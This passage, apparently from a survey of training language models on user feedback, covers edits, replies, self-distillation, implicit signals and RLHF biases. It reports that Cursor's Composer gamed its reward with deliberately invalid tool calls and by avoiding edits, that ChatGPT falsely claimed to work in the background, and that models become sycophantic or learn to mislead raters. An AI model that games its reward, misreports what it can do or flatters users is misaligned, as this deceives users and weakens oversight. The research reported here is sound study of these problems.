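| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Sum of both losses | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitating thorough edits to summaries almost halved the cost, while imitating partial edits hardly helped. Training on preference pairs worked best for emails, but when the edits were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training. Both combinations were safer because they were never more than about 0.16 behind the best method, while imitation was up to 0.58 behind and preference pairs up to 0.87.

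Misra and colleagues did not test the cost method, which they found hard to implement. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring. Real users may edit less consistently than a language model following a list of preferences.

### Edits that add new facts

Real edits can also contain information that the model could not have known. A doctor who corrects an AI-written note may add a test result that arrived after the model wrote the note. If developers train on the edited note, the model learns to make up test results.

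In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 notes from a commercial product that drafts medical records from conversations with patients. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support.

Because real edits of this kind are private, the researchers built a public substitute. Three small models summarized 5,821 hospital stays from an open data set, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match the ones doctors had written. The researchers then fine-tuned each small model on the edited versions. Qwen2.5-7B's score for overlap with the medical terms in the doctors' summaries rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but its score for factual accuracy, judged against the patient's earlier notes on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

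Jeong and colleagues undo the unsupported changes before training. GPT-5.5 splits each edit into its smallest separate changes, checks each against the model's input and restores the original text where it finds no support. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement in overlap and lost little or no accuracy. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, they found the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine. The filter helped even though GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians only about 78 percent of the time on which changes had support.

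### Learning from the user's next message

Most people who get a poor answer in a chat reply to it instead of editing it, and the model can often use the reply to write a better answer within that conversation. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) make that improvement permanent through self-distillation, which here means training the model to respond without the user's reply as it already does when given the reply.

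The model does not write a new answer. It reads its original answer twice, once with only the earlier conversation and once with the user's reply added to the request, and computes the probability of each token both times. The difference between the logarithms is the token's advantage:

**advantage = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)**

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

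Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.30 in the original conversation, but 0.03 once it has seen the complaint. The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.30) = −2.3, which strongly discourages the model from continuing the sentence. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its advantage is only +0.1, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against both tokens.

The method needs no raters, reward model or rewritten answers. It also seems to ignore most irrelevant replies. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative advantages. When the user instead moved on to an unrelated multiplication problem, the advantages were close to zero throughout.

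### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 user replies. The original answers came from older OpenAI models, so the data were off-policy. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the first row, measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, with a correction for length.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
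|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following checkable instructions | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard coding and math prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge questions | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The smaller model gained most on general requests but got slightly worse at hard coding and math. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

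The choice of conversations matters too. These 14,000 came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3 percent of the original chats. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4.

Other researchers have had less success. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 15,000 interactions from the same source of chats. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval fell from 44.5 to 41.8, and the model became less accurate on knowledge questions. A different way of training on users' replies, described in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), improved results on one test of conversation but not on a harder one. Training on raw replies can evidently improve a model, but developers can't assume that it will.

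### What a useful hint contains

Self-distillation can also use other hints, such as correct solutions or error messages from a program. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming problems, where the hint was a successful attempt plus any error messages. Three models improved by 18 to 23 points on the problems they trained on. On new problems, their scores fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points because they had learned particular solutions, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. In science and tool use, training one model on a single domain lowered its average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points in four of five cases.

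A correct solution may be a poor hint because it does not show where the model's own attempt went wrong. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked the errors in models' failed attempts at logic and mathematics problems. They then measured how much a hint changed the token probabilities at those errors, compared with error-free passages of the same attempt. The correct solution changed the probabilities only slightly more at the errors than elsewhere. A written critique changed them much more at the errors and made the wrong tokens less likely.

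The critic, GPT-5.2, had seen the same correct solution, but it also compared that solution with the failed attempt to find the error. A model that only computes token probabilities does not make this comparison, and small models make it badly even when asked to write a critique. Qwen3-1.7B pointed to a place within five sentences of a marked error in about 20 percent of failed attempts, compared with about 60 percent for GPT-5.2.

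Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and gave a reason. The quote contributed most to focusing the changes on the error, and the reason contributed most to making the wrong tokens less likely. On logic puzzles, the downward effect on those tokens was 0.62 standard deviations with the full critique, 0.47 with the reason alone and 0.16 with the quote alone. A user who writes "the second step is wrong because you counted Anna twice" instead of just "wrong" therefore identifies the error and explains it.

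Hints can also damage a model's reasoning. A model that has seen the solution is less likely to write "wait" and reconsider, so training on its probabilities can discourage reconsidering when it would help. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that such training can impair the search for an answer in models that reason at length. In tests by Maniparambil and colleagues, critiques had the opposite effect, making words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after an error. Their training runs were small, so it is uncertain whether critiques avoid the damage at full scale.

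### Hints written by machines

Written feedback can also come from the training system instead of a user. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, its coding model, with short written hints placed at the point where the model had gone wrong. For example, the model might call a program that does not exist, receive the error "Tool not found" and still finish the task. The final score hardly reflects this mistake, so the training system adds a reminder listing the available programs just before the faulty step. The reminder makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. The system then trains the model toward those probabilities without the reminder, for that step only.

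Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Composer 2.5 had harder training tasks and other changes too, so its overall improvement does not show how much the hints contributed.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a method that turns what happened later in a task into a short hint for each earlier step. In a more direct comparison, the method matched or beat GRPO across three tests and two model sizes, with one-eighth as many practice runs.

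### Which corrections apply to everyone

A correction that suits one person can be wrong for another. If a recipe says to boil pasta for an hour, the model should learn to correct the error for everyone. But it should not learn a request to make a pasta recipe vegan as a general rule, because it would then leave out the cheese for people who wanted it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded such requests from their tests. They used a language model as the filter, which judged that 47.9 percent of the critical feedback from real chats applied to everyone. A human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its decisions. Some feedback applies to only one kind of request. *RLVF* (2024), an early study of the problem, includes an instruction to use cooking analogies when teaching chemistry, which would be odd in a history lesson.

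Even experts find it hard to judge how broadly a correction applies. Jeong and colleagues asked three nurse practitioners whether each of 25 edits was a general improvement or a personal preference. All three agreed on only 16, and GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 13. Removing the edits that GPT-5.5 labeled personal also removed some useful ones.

A developer can train a version of a model to suit one person's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After Qwen3-4B had adapted to this user over 50 interactions, an LLM judge preferred it to the original model more than 85 percent of the time.

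### Separating fixes from refinements

Li and colleagues built a system called SLIFT that sorts corrections by scope before training on them. The model first splits a user's reply into separate points, then compares each one with the original request and gives it one of three labels:

- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy this point.
- **Refinement:** the point is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could do without it.
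- **Unusable:** the point is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something else.

The label depends on the user's request as well as the wording of the feedback. "It should be vegan" is a refinement if the user asked for a pasta recipe, but a fix if they asked for a vegan recipe and got one with Parmesan. In the real conversations that Li and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B labeled 43 percent of the points as refinements, 38 percent as unusable and 19 percent as fixes, the only label that supports a change for everyone.

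SLIFT adds two small sets of trainable weights to the model, called the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns only from fixes, through self-distillation with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The Specialist takes the request and the Generalist's answer, and either keeps the answer or suggests a refinement, which the Generalist then adds. The Specialist learns from past refinements but may suggest one only if the current request or answer makes it relevant. For example, after a refinement that made a pasta recipe vegan, it should not make the next one vegan without such a clue. However, it also cannot retain the fact that a particular user is vegan.

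SLIFT training on real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's scores from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval and from 82.6 to 86.4 on following checkable instructions. Accuracy on knowledge questions stayed about the same. The next table shows how a larger model, Ministral3-14B, performed when the researchers removed parts of the system. The first column comes from separate training on simulated feedback.

| Version | Average on new tasks (simulated feedback) | Following instructions | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
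|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| One label for the whole reply | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Labels assigned without seeing the request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Fixes and refinements both taught to the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Refinements discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist never taught to keep an answer | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

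Teaching refinements as general rules worked about as well as discarding them, so most of their value came from applying them selectively. A Specialist that had not learned to leave good answers unchanged made the model worse at following instructions than it was before training. In the full system, the Specialist changed only about 12 or 13 percent of the answers on these two tests and none of the answers to knowledge questions.

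Li and colleagues also compared feedback from real and simulated users. A judge model classified a user's first reply as fully usable if it concerned the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could guide a change. Simulated users met this standard on 97 percent of tasks and real users on 50 percent. Experiments with simulated users, including those of Misra and colleagues, therefore probably make learning from corrections look easier than it is.

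SLIFT's labels record a correction's scope, not whether it is true. If a user "corrects" the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney, the labeling step has no source to check, so only the model's own knowledge can keep it from accepting the error. In the earlier example of users objecting to answers, almost half of the objections were mistaken. Developers should therefore check factual corrections against a reliable source before training on them, since a false one would affect everybody's answers.

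## Learning from the users of a released product

A popular product yields more feedback than a company could afford to buy from raters. Most of it is implicit feedback. People act for their own purposes, and the developer infers a judgment from what they do. For example, a shopper clicks on a search result to see the product, not to grade its title. Such signals require no extra effort from users and come even from people who never rate anything, but the developer has to work out what they mean.

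### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or star rating | The user liked something, though perhaps only the tone | Little, unless the user could check the answer |
| Accepted suggestion | It fitted what the user was about to do | The user saw no error at a glance |
| Edit that stays in place | The user still wanted it later | It has survived some use, but may contain a hidden fault |
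| Repeated request | The first answer probably missed something | The answer may have been wrong, or the user may want another version |
| Complaint | It often names what was missing | Strong evidence if the user saw the result fail, weaker otherwise |
| Silence | The user may be satisfied or may have given up | Almost nothing |

Later signals are usually better evidence of accuracy because the user has had time to find out whether the output was right. A programmer can accept a line of code before running it, but if the line is still there a week later, it has probably run without causing obvious trouble. But a user's silence is ambiguous however long it lasts. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and then leaves may be satisfied with the answer or may be looking for a better one elsewhere.

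### Star ratings on eBay

An early study of eBay found explicit ratings almost useless. The site let shoppers rate its machine translations of product titles from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analyzed ratings for 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish, half of which had five stars. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and the correlation between their average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, practically zero.

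Shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or their experience with the purchase. The annotators also disagreed among themselves (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12), so the low correlation does not prove that the shoppers were wrong. One title, for a packet of bean seeds, averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from annotators. The translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the name of the purple variety to that of the green one, so the shoppers' low rating may have been justified.

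Training on the star ratings did not improve the translations. The original model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 28.4. Training directly on the ratings gave 28.2, and so did training on randomly shuffled ratings. Another method used a reward model trained to predict the ratings. The predicted ratings rose, but the translations needed more editing to match the human versions because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

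Training the model to imitate only the five-star translations raised its score to 34.4, while training it on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2. The original model had never seen product titles, and it improved by seeing some, whatever their ratings. Without the random comparison, a developer might have attributed this improvement to the ratings.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with shoppers' searches. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. A click on a title suggested that the product was relevant, and the query contained the shopper's own words for it, so the researchers rewarded translations that used those words. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for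 a lock.

After this training, titles contained 68.1 percent of the words in the queries, compared with 63.2 percent for the best model trained without the reward. BLEU hardly changed (34.5 compared with 34.4), so the benefit was mainly in relevance. The researchers had to combine the reward with ordinary training on translations because the model would otherwise have learned to write titles that contained only the query.

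### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that unwanted suggestions are distracting, and that sometimes even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when not to make a suggestion.

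Suppose the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. They can set these rewards:

- accepted suggestion: 0.75
- rejected suggestion: −0.25
- no suggestion: 0

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

The expected reward is +0.15 at p = 0.4, so the model should show the suggestion, but −0.15 at p = 0.1, where showing nothing is better. In general, rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection make a suggestion worth showing only when p is above t. The penalty for wrong answers that makes it worthwhile to say "I don't know" follows the same rule on a different scale. Tab's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

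In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, filtered its suggestions with a small separate model, according to an analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. The model used 11 features to score each situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Such a filter can hide bad suggestions, but Cursor wanted to train Tab not to produce them.

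Cursor trains Tab in a repeating cycle:

1. It releases a version of the model to users.
2. It records which suggestions they accept and reject.
3. It adjusts the weights to make rewarded behavior more likely.
4. It releases the new version and starts again.

Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Speed matters because the calculation in step 3 is valid only for on-policy data.

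The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both changes are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. The improvement is therefore mostly fewer interruptions, and it doesn't show that the accepted code was correct more often.

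### Composer's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar cycle for Composer, its coding agent. Composer's main training takes place in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer well but not the person who directs the agent. Training on real use avoids that problem. Each cycle takes about five hours:

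1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to change the weights and updates the model.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large amount of data. Data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimization.

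Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which users randomly receive one of two versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3 percent less time. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error. Users may have complained less partly because the agent was faster. Edits that stay in the code are better evidence of accuracy than accepted suggestions, but they can still contain unnoticed bugs.

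### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, the training system discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

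In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the code it edited, so asking a question avoided a possible penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed the model back toward editing, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

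Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will object. Their objections protect against gaming only if the reward reflects them. In the second case, Cursor found the problem by monitoring Composer's behavior. A simple count, such as the share of requests that lead to an edit, can reveal a problem that the reward does not show.

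Most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Thanks after a failure

Thanks from users are an imperfect reward for training a chatbot or customer-service agent, because people also thank an assistant that has failed. If 300 of 1,000 attempts fail, and users thank the assistant after 60 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, then 90 of the 510 thanks follow a failure.

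| | Attempts | Thanked |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 700 | 420 |
| Failures | 300 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 510 |

Of the 510 thanked attempts, 90 (18 percent) are failures, compared with 30 percent of all attempts. A model trained on the thanked attempts would still learn from those failures, even if the software never misread a message.

The share of thanked attempts that are failures also depends on how good the model already is. If 700 attempts fail and users thank the model at the same rates, they thank 180 successes and 210 failures, so the share is 54 percent. The same users who provide mostly good examples for a strong model therefore provide mostly bad ones for a weak model. If training on the bad examples makes the model fail more often, an even larger share of its next examples will be bad.

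### Small models that train every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested whether this kind of decline happens, in 127 simulated deployments of small models that lasted up to a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a model with 0.6 billion weights worked for a simulated customer. Each day had the same routine:

1. The model attempted 30 shopping tasks, and the customer reacted to each result.
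2. A judge selected the attempts that were good enough to learn from.
3. At night, fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights using these lessons and recent earlier ones.
4. The model regularly took a test on other tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

The first experiment compared several judges over 14 days. Before training, the model scored about 13.

| How the lessons were chosen | Average score on day 14 |
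|---|---|
| By the true result | 63.2 |
| By the customer's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| By the model itself | 27.0 |
| By the model itself, after hearing the customer | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

Models that evaluated their own output improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp ran five such models for a year, and these also received customer feedback. Their average score at the end was 5, lower than before training.

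A separate model that reads only the request and the customer's reaction seems a better judge, because the model in training cannot influence it. This worked fairly well when the simulated customers reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made them more realistic, so that they sometimes gave up politely. In one case, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model in training bought nothing. The customer replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left, and the separate model gave this the highest possible score.

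Three of the five models in this experiment learned from such reactions on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Most of what these models learned was a simple skill, completing a purchase. Across the WebShop experiments, models bought something in 19 percent of test tasks before training, but in only 4 percent after a collapse.

### Waiting for a clear verdict

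An improved reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It misread 1.0 percent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the earlier version. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59 percent instead of 70 percent. The test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp had built the new reader after seeing the failure and included a very similar reply in its instructions.

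With the new reader, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true results. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single attempt in which it politely gave up. The other four declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10 percent of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true results, but Kongsilp does not know whether this caused the decline.

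### When users cannot see the result

The WebShop customers always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel all their booked flights. The agent failed to do this, but the customer thanked it, and the conversation became a lesson.

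Of the conversations that the reader selected, 80 percent were failures. The reader had understood the customers correctly, but the customers did not know that the agent had failed. Their thanks were barely more useful than random selection. One of the larger models completed 17 percent of its practice tasks in the first five days, so a random selection would have contained about 83 percent failures.

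After 30 days of training on customers' reactions, the share of test tasks that the larger models, with 1.7 billion weights, completed fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. Training on true results also lowered the overall share, to 13 percent, perhaps because about three-quarters of the successful examples concerned airline bookings. On airline tasks alone, the models trained on true results completed 35 percent, and those trained on customers' reactions completed 2 percent.

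Across 97 WebShop deployments, models tended to have lower final scores when failures made up a larger share of their lessons in the first 14 days (correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces almost only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 models trained on a reader's verdicts, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those had final scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 finished at 28 or higher, and the one that finished lower had never learned from anything.

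All of these customers were simulated, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the effects may differ in size with real customers and larger models. But the problem with unseen results does not depend on the size of the model. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified results where they exist. He also proposes learning from what people do instead of what they say. If a customer thanks the agent for a purchase but returns it a week later, the return is the better signal.

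### Complaints that point to faults

A company can also use user reactions to find faults without using them as a reward. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. A reasoning model then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and software groups the problems by theme.

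One user who had felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its center was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user questioned it. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without specifying whether to delete certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. The wrong assumption became obvious only when the user ran the code and complained, so a rater who read the code beforehand could easily have missed it. In a third case, ChatGPT said it would work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

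Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. If 1 percent of other conversations contained a violation, reviewers would find violations in about 20 of every 1,000 conversations where the mood worsened, compared with 10 of every 1,000 others. Selecting conversations by mood saves reviewers work, but most of the selected conversations could still contain no violations.

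OpenAI does not train models to improve users' mood in this way. A model rewarded for keeping people happy could learn to flatter them, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The search can miss a false answer that pleases the user, so a company still needs to check some conversations that ended well.

### Flagged errors as a test

OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error, after removing identifying details. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), an LLM judge with web access checks the new answers for factual errors, so the test doesn't depend on the user being right about the facts.

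The company has used these conversations in several releases, including those described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | Individual claims 23% more likely to be correct, answers with any error 3% less frequent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
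| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 differ because it made more claims per answer than GPT-5.4. If each claim independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one error. With 20 claims and a 5 percent chance of error in each, that chance is still 64 percent. A user who needs every claim to be right would hardly notice the improvement.

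For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured how often the new model repeated the specific error the user had flagged, and found that it did so significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure shows more directly whether OpenAI has fixed a known fault, but it depends on the user having been right about the error.

The test covers difficult cases, so its error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. It also includes only errors that someone noticed. A comparison can favor the new model if the older model wrote many of the flagged answers, because some of those errors happened by chance and an equally accurate model would not repeat all of them.

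### What users are told and can refuse

OpenAI says it may train on content from personal accounts, including ChatGPT conversations, unless the user opts out, and that opting out covers only new conversations. If someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still use the entire conversation for training.

Users can also start a temporary chat. OpenAI says it does not use these chats to improve its models while they remain temporary. The default is reversed for business products, where OpenAI does not train on inputs and outputs unless the organization chooses to share them.

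Permission to train on a conversation can mean that people will read it. Cox reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations, and that most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably don't realize this. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

The contractors do not see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledges that its privacy filter can miss sensitive details. Some conversations come with a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where the person may live. This helps a reviewer judge relevance but also makes the person easier to identify.

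If lawyers and doctors mostly use business accounts or opt out of having their conversations used for training, their complaints will rarely reach the training data, even though they are among the users best able to recognize legal or medical errors. A company that wants this feedback has to ask for it, for instance by inviting organizations to share selected conversations.

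## When people approve of outputs that are wrong

The simulated customers described earlier could not see the agent's mistakes, so they thanked it even when it had failed. People also approve of answers that contain mistakes in text they have just read. Checking a claim usually takes much longer than reading it, and people check even less after an assistant has asked them about their preferences. Instead, they rely on features they notice at once, such as a confident tone, fluent writing, length, or agreement with their own opinion. Good answers often have these features, but a model trained on approval can learn to produce them without being accurate.

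### Confident wording

In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of crowd workers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less, so an overall score can hide both.

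The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions about tone and wording. Crowd workers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
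| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found an error in about a quarter of them. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Their figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction and concede they were not strictly unbiased.

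The researchers instructed the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. They also had trouble judging accuracy separately from relevance. When shown an answer to a different question, they marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, even though the truth of its claims did not depend on the question.

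More assertive answers received higher overall scores (correlation 0.68), and so did longer ones, until they became repetitive. Tone may not have caused the higher scores, since good answers may sound more assertive anyway. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality, because the models also differed in other ways.

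### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model can either agree or correct it. Before training, the model agrees 20 percent of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply in 55 percent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 points higher. If the replies differ in no other way, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes:

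**new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(1/β)**

The old odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With β = 0.1, training multiplies them by 7.4, to 1.86, which is a probability of 65 percent. The raters' preference was only 5 points from an even split, but the model's probability of agreeing with the false belief rose by 45 points. The next table shows this probability after training under other assumptions.

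| Comparisons in which raters prefer agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

The effect works in both directions. If raters lean slightly toward the correction, strong training nearly eliminates the false agreement.

A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects it. They prove that the direction of a small training step depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one, not on which kind wins more often. A few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing reply can therefore outweigh many in which a slight majority prefers it. Suppose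 raters choose agreement 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so training reduces agreement.

The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it did so only once in 1,000 attempts, then with the same 55 percent bias and a β of 0.1, the trained model would still agree less than 1 percent of the time.

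Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for this bias. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

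They also conjecture, but have not tested, that people who rate replies to their own requests will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If so, a product's users will give more biased ratings than hired raters on questions where users may hold false beliefs, even though users know better what they wanted.

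### Convincing people without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether people's judgments were right.

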